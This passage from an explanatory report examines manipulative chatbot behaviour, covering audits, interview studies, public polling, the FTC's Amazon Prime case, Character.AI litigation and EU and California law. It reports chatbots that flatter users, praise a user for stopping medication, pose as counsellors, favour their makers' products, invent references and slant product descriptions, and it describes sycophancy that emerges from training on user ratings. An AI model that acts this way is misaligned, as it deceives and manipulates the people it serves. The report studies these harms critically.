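Audits are least useful for addressing Ana's main worry, that someone has paid for the recommendation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai were already showing advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues studied them in 2025. By May 2026, according to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI had announced that the free versions of ChatGPT would show them too. Before that, ChatGPT was already suggesting products and sending people to particular websites, and users could not tell whether a suggestion came from their own history, ordinary search results, a commission, or something in the model's training.

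Some chatbots promote their own paid features or their makers' products. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that turned out to require a paid upgrade. In DarkBench, GPT-4o judged that models favoured their makers' products in 29% of replies to questions about AI companies and chatbots. The rate was 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B. These answers resemble advertising, but a model may also praise its maker because its training data included more about that company.

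Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies choose moments of distress to show advertisements, although a chatbot would be well placed to recognise such moments. They also cite research in which LLMs recommended products more favourably than the models' internal assessments justified. Training on human ratings seems to be the cause, so a recommendation can be slanted even when nobody has paid for it.

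As of late 2026, none of these audits has measured how often payment changes what a deployed chatbot recommends. An auditor can count labelled advertisements, as Mathur and colleagues counted timers. But in the book-shopping experiment, much of the influence seemed to come from the chatbot's unlabelled descriptions of the books. To detect this from outside, an auditor could ask the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise and check whether the unlabelled parts of the answers change. If the retailer gave auditors its instructions to the chatbot, a single line about the $900 machine might show whether payment affected the recommendation.

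### Effect and intent

Counting how often a pattern appears does not show how much it affects people. The most common patterns on shopping sites were claims about scarce stock and expiring offers, yet urgency did not increase sign-ups in the sham-offer experiment. Hidden information did, but the crawler rarely found hidden charges or subscriptions. In chat, too, the number of manipulative cues has poorly predicted how many people change their minds. ImpactBench, a benchmark described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, is meant to predict effects on people by simulating longer conversations, but its accuracy is limited by how closely its simulated users resemble real people. De Freitas and colleagues used a sounder method, testing the replies they had counted in the apps on randomly assigned people.

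It is also hard to establish intent from an audit. Di Geronimo and colleagues did not try to judge intent, because a designer may have made a mistake, obeyed a manager or copied another app. Mathur and colleagues came closer by looking at the shops' suppliers as well. They identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made deceptive patterns, two of which openly advertised features that enabled deceptive messages.

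With chatbots, a bad reply can come from more places. The gap between PolyBuzz's 59% and Flourish's zero suggests that a company's choices matter, but on Character.ai, for example, users create many of the characters. A possessive goodbye there might come from the character's description, the model's training or the company's instructions, and the reply looks the same in each case.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. They also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the riskier reply. A company that trains its chatbot to please users could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to, and notice only that its ratings had improved. This would be one of Brignull's profitable accidents, unless someone at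 the company noticed the sycophancy and chose not to correct it. Finding out whether anyone did would require internal messages and training records, which courts can demand but auditors seldom see.

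## Interviews, surveys and enforcement cases

Interviews and surveys show what users make of a chatbot's replies, and lawsuits can reveal what a company's staff knew.

### What people notice in a chatbot's replies

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about eleven short exchanges with a chatbot. They reviewed 482 reports in two public databases and based the exchanges on real incidents. For each exchange, participants read two replies to the same request in random order, one manipulative and the other similar in length and tone but without the manipulation. Participants did not know that every pair contained a manipulative reply. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which one they preferred, and who was responsible for any manipulation.

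The table shows the three manipulations that most people noticed and the three that fewest did.

| Manipulation | What the chatbot did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Played a Disney princess and became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Recommended lamps for sale when asked which colour of light helps sleep | 31 of 34 |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 of 34 |
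| Wordiness | Explained a simple coding error at great length | 19 of 34 |
| Flattery | Gave an inflated estimate of the user's IQ | 17 of 34 |
| Undisclosed sources | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 of 34 |

In the other five exchanges, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, slanted an answer about an election, asked an intimate question without warning, drew personal conclusions from earlier messages, and listed academic references it had apparently made up.

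Participants noticed about 7.5 of the eleven manipulations on average, or 68%, but Shi and colleagues also report that participants recognised 310 of the 374 cases, or 83%. If someone saw nothing wrong, the interviewer explained the manipulation before continuing, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only then. Shi and colleagues also report two different numbers of participants who recognised the flattery, 17 in one part of the results and 25 in another.

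Even the lower figure probably overstates how much people notice in everyday use. The interviewer asked about manipulation eleven times, and participants always had a neutral reply for comparison. Participants were also all under 30 and used LLMs regularly, and many were studying computing or design.

Each manipulation appeared in only one exchange, so the results depend on how obvious that example was. Nobody had asked for the lamps, which came with names and prices. In the book-shopping experiment, the promotion was in the descriptions, and few participants reported bias when there were no labels. Ana would probably notice if the retailer's chatbot started listing things she had not asked about, but a remark about the noisy $600 machine would look like part of the answer.

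### Why flattery and wordiness pass as help

Participants were quick to object when a reply broke a strong social rule, pried into private matters, pushed a product or wasted their time. They often accepted flattery because people expect a chatbot to be nice, and wordy replies because a long answer can seem thorough. One participant called the chatbot's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming". Others focused on the task and paid little attention to the wording as long as the answer contained what they needed.

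A few participants doubted themselves instead of the chatbot. One woman, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would have believed she was in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Overall, though, people's ratings of their own understanding had no clear connection with how much they noticed. Having seen a particular trick before seemed to help more. One participant spotted the invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match its claims.

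The participant who found the praise heart-warming felt deceived once she read the neutral reply, which advised the user to speak to a healthcare provider. Chatbot users normally see only one reply, so they have nothing to compare it with. Ana could get some protection by comparing her chatbot's answer with one from a second chatbot whose owner does not sell washing machines.

Participants who had recognised a manipulation still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases (18%). Only 1 of 31 preferred the reply that recommended lamps, but 8 of 25 preferred the flattery. One participant knew the IQ estimate was too generous but liked having a definite number. Another said that if he was talking to a chatbot for fun, an intimate question made the conversation more fun.

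The preference was strongest for the paywalled article, where 10 of 19 chose the manipulative reply. This is weak evidence that people enjoy manipulation, because the reply gave readers what they had asked for and any harm fell mostly on the publisher.

Participants also disagreed about who was to blame. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For the invented references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six blamed the user for believing the flattery. People seem to blame the company when a false statement looks like a design choice, and the model when it looks like a malfunction. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Shi and colleagues argue that the organisations that build and deploy the system should nonetheless be responsible.

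### How this compares with deceptive web pages

Recognition varied just as much on web pages. In Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey, most participants recognised the pressure on the hotel page, but few fully recognised the design that obscured how to delete an account. In both studies, people noticed pressure but overlooked things that were missing or looked ordinary. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *AI-Powered Deception* (2025) describes deceptive patterns in chat as more embedded and subtle than earlier ones. That description fits flattery and wordiness better than it fits the lamps. The two studies' recognition rates cannot be compared directly, because survey participants saw each web page only briefly and saw no neutral version.

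The clearer difference is in how people react afterwards. According to Shi and colleagues, people who recognise a trick on a website typically dislike it and try to avoid it, and they overwhelmingly blame the company. A compliment, unlike a pre-ticked box, can be pleasant even when the person knows why it is there. Still, the interviewees were responding to imaginary situations, so their answers do not show whether those who rejected the flattering reply would also ignore its advice.

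### Stated trust and actual use

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 US adults. Asked how often they could trust AI-generated information, 21% said most or almost all of the time, 49% said some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. These figures had barely changed in a year, while the share who had used AI to research a topic had risen from 37% to 51%.

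A survey in July and August by AP-NORC (2026) found a similar mixture. In it, 49% of adults had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search was reliable, but daily chatbot use had risen from 6% in 2024 to 11%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) put daily use at about a quarter of adults in February. The two estimates of daily use may differ because of how the pollsters worded their questions, so it is safer to compare answers to the same question over time.

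Some people distrust chatbots and avoid them, which explains part of the contrast between trust and use. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, and many of them give accuracy as a reason. But if 51% of adults have used AI for research and only 21% trust it most of the time, at least 30% have used it for research without that level of trust.

In October 2025, Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* found that 18% of people who got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, while 48% called it highly convenient. Among those who got health information from healthcare providers, 65% called it highly accurate. In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that a quarter of all adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Of those who used chatbots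 for health in any way, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful.

One reason people might rely on AI they say they do not trust is that the alternatives are slower or more expensive. In the June survey, 28% of adults said they used chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% said they did so because chatbots were cheap or free. Another reason is that pollsters ask about AI in general, while people rely on one answer at a time. Someone who trusts AI "some of the time" may rely on a chatbot for the width of a washing machine but not for its noise level, which would be well-calibrated trust.

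A less reassuring possibility is that people's general caution has little effect on what they do with a particular answer. Students in Jones and colleagues' study often followed the always-wrong adviser even though they rated it as unreliable. Pollsters cannot distinguish sensible selective use from careless use, because they do not know whether the chatbot's answers were right. In a better survey, researchers would ask people to find the last answer they acted on and say whether they had checked it, and would then check it themselves.

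In Pew's October survey, 45% of those who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. The frequent users may have had good experiences, or may have used chatbots more because they trusted them from the start. They may also have failed to notice the errors.

### What the Amazon case revealed

Users can only guess at a company's motives. In its case over Prime, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained internal documents in which Amazon staff discussed problems with enrolment and cancellation. When it announced the settlement, the FTC quoted one remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and another that called leading people to unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

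The remarks suggest that some employees knew people were subscribing by mistake, which no screenshot could have shown. That makes it hard to call the later sign-ups accidental on Amazon's part, even if the original design was careless. The remarks do not show who decided to keep the design. The FTC, as Amazon's opponent, chose these quotations, and whoever wrote "cancer" may have been trying to get the problem fixed.

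The main law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). According to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*, a company may renew a subscription automatically only if it discloses the important terms first, obtains informed consent and provides a simple way to cancel. Judge John Chun decided some of the issues on 17 September 2025, five days before the trial began. The table is based on Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

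| Issue | Position when the parties settled |
|---|---|
| Did ROSCA apply, although customers had clicked a sign-up button? | The judge ruled that it did |
| Did Amazon collect billing details before disclosing the terms? | The judge ruled that it did, which broke the law |
| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | Undecided |
| Did customers give informed consent? | Undecided |
| Was there a simple way to cancel? | Undecided |

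On the last issue, the judge noted that clicking "End Membership" did not end the membership and that customers had to reaffirm their decision three times. But the parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, so the jury never decided the claims about confusing consent and obstructed cancellation, which come closest to what people usually mean by deceptive patterns. The only violation the judge found was that Amazon asked for billing details before it disclosed its terms.

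### Proceedings over companion chatbots

As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether the central allegations in the main proceedings over companion chatbots were true. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2024 after her son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could hear the evidence.

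A day after the settlement order, Kentucky became the first US state to sue an AI chatbot company, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of marketing Character.AI as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. The complaint also alleges that some characters called themselves therapists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

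Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general sought protections for users in any sale of the business. Their investigation had identified "potential" violations of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

The company then planned to auction the platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, reports that Oregon's attorney general objected because the buyer would have no obligation to protect the chats. People who had confided in a character were therefore vulnerable to a company they had never heard of, whether or not they trusted the character.

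Other official action is still at an early stage. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information about how companion chatbots affect children. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general that its social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) quote Colorado's attorney general as saying that chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

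The FTC could build its case against Amazon on buttons and text that employees had created. Kentucky's case relies partly on similar evidence, the chatbot company's safety claims. Arizona's attorney general also accuses OpenAI of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). A safety claim has a human author and fixed wording, even if the chatbot's replies do not. To prove that a company intended its chatbot's manipulative replies, investigators would also need its internal records.

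### The law in late 2026

Five rules in the European Union and California deal directly with deceptive interfaces, manipulative AI or bots that hide what they are. The last column shows how they apply to Ana's retailer and its chatbot, Sophie.

| Rule | Main requirement | Would it help Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 (since February 2024) | Online platforms must not design or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice | Probably not, because a shop that sells only its own stock is not normally an online platform |
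| EU AI Act, Article 5 (since February 2025) | AI systems must not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful, because an extra $300 may not be significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | Chatbots must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious | Yes, but only by telling her that Sophie is software |
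| California's bot-disclosure law (since July 2019) | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence a vote | Only if the retailer meant to mislead her |
| California's companion-chatbot law (since January 2026) | Operators must disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could think it human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | No, because it exempts chatbots used only for customer service |

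California's companion chatbot law also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator.

### Where the rules miss generated speech

Much of this law concerns the layout of an interface or the identity of the speaker. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a "user interface" that subverts people's choices. The Digital Services Act gives three examples: making one option more prominent, asking repeatedly for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

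Some of these ideas apply easily to conversational agents. If Ana bought a repair plan through Sophie and Sophie argued with her three times before cancelling it, the conversation would obstruct her much as the Prime pages obstructed Amazon's customers. The ideas are harder to apply to the remark about the noisy $600 machine, because both machines are equally easy to buy and only the description is slanted.

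The disclosure rules in Article 50 and California's two laws have a different weakness. They concern AI labels, which did not detectably reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Showing people the chatbot's instructions did reduce it, but none of these rules requires the retailer to reveal that it told Sophie to favour the $900 machine.

Rules that depend on intent are also hard to apply when a tactic emerged in training without anyone designing it. California's bot law requires an intent to mislead. The AI Act's ban covers effects as well as objectives, but the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether it applies to a chatbot that guilt-trips users when no developer intended it to.

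Even a successful case would need a new kind of remedy. The settlement forbids Amazon to use a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". A court could forbid the retailer to have Sophie say that careful parents do not skimp on their children's clothes, but the model could generate the same appeal in other words. A workable order would have to cover the retailer's instructions to the model and set a standard for tested conversations, such as a limit on how often independent auditors find unfounded warnings about cheaper machines.

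However, general consumer law may already cover many of these cases. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices regardless of the type of interface. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if no one meant to deceive them. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling in any medium. If Sophie falsely says that only two machines are left, it makes little legal difference that a model wrote the sentence.

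The Amazon case supports this argument. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's new rule on cancelling subscriptions in July 2025, but two months later the agency obtained its settlement with Amazon under existing statutes. According to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*, the resulting order requires Amazon to let customers cancel through the same medium they used to sign up, a requirement that would work in chat without any change.

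A small Canadian case is closer to Ana's situation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

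The argument is strong for false statements and hidden payments but weaker for flattery and appeals to guilt, which may contain no false claim. The EU directive covers traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, but a tired parent might struggle to prove that a remark about the baby met that standard.

A slanted comparison may well count as a misleading omission, but someone has to find it first. Ana has no reason to complain if every sentence she reads is true. Requiring that the conversations and the retailer's instructions be kept and opened to inspection might therefore help more than banning more designs.
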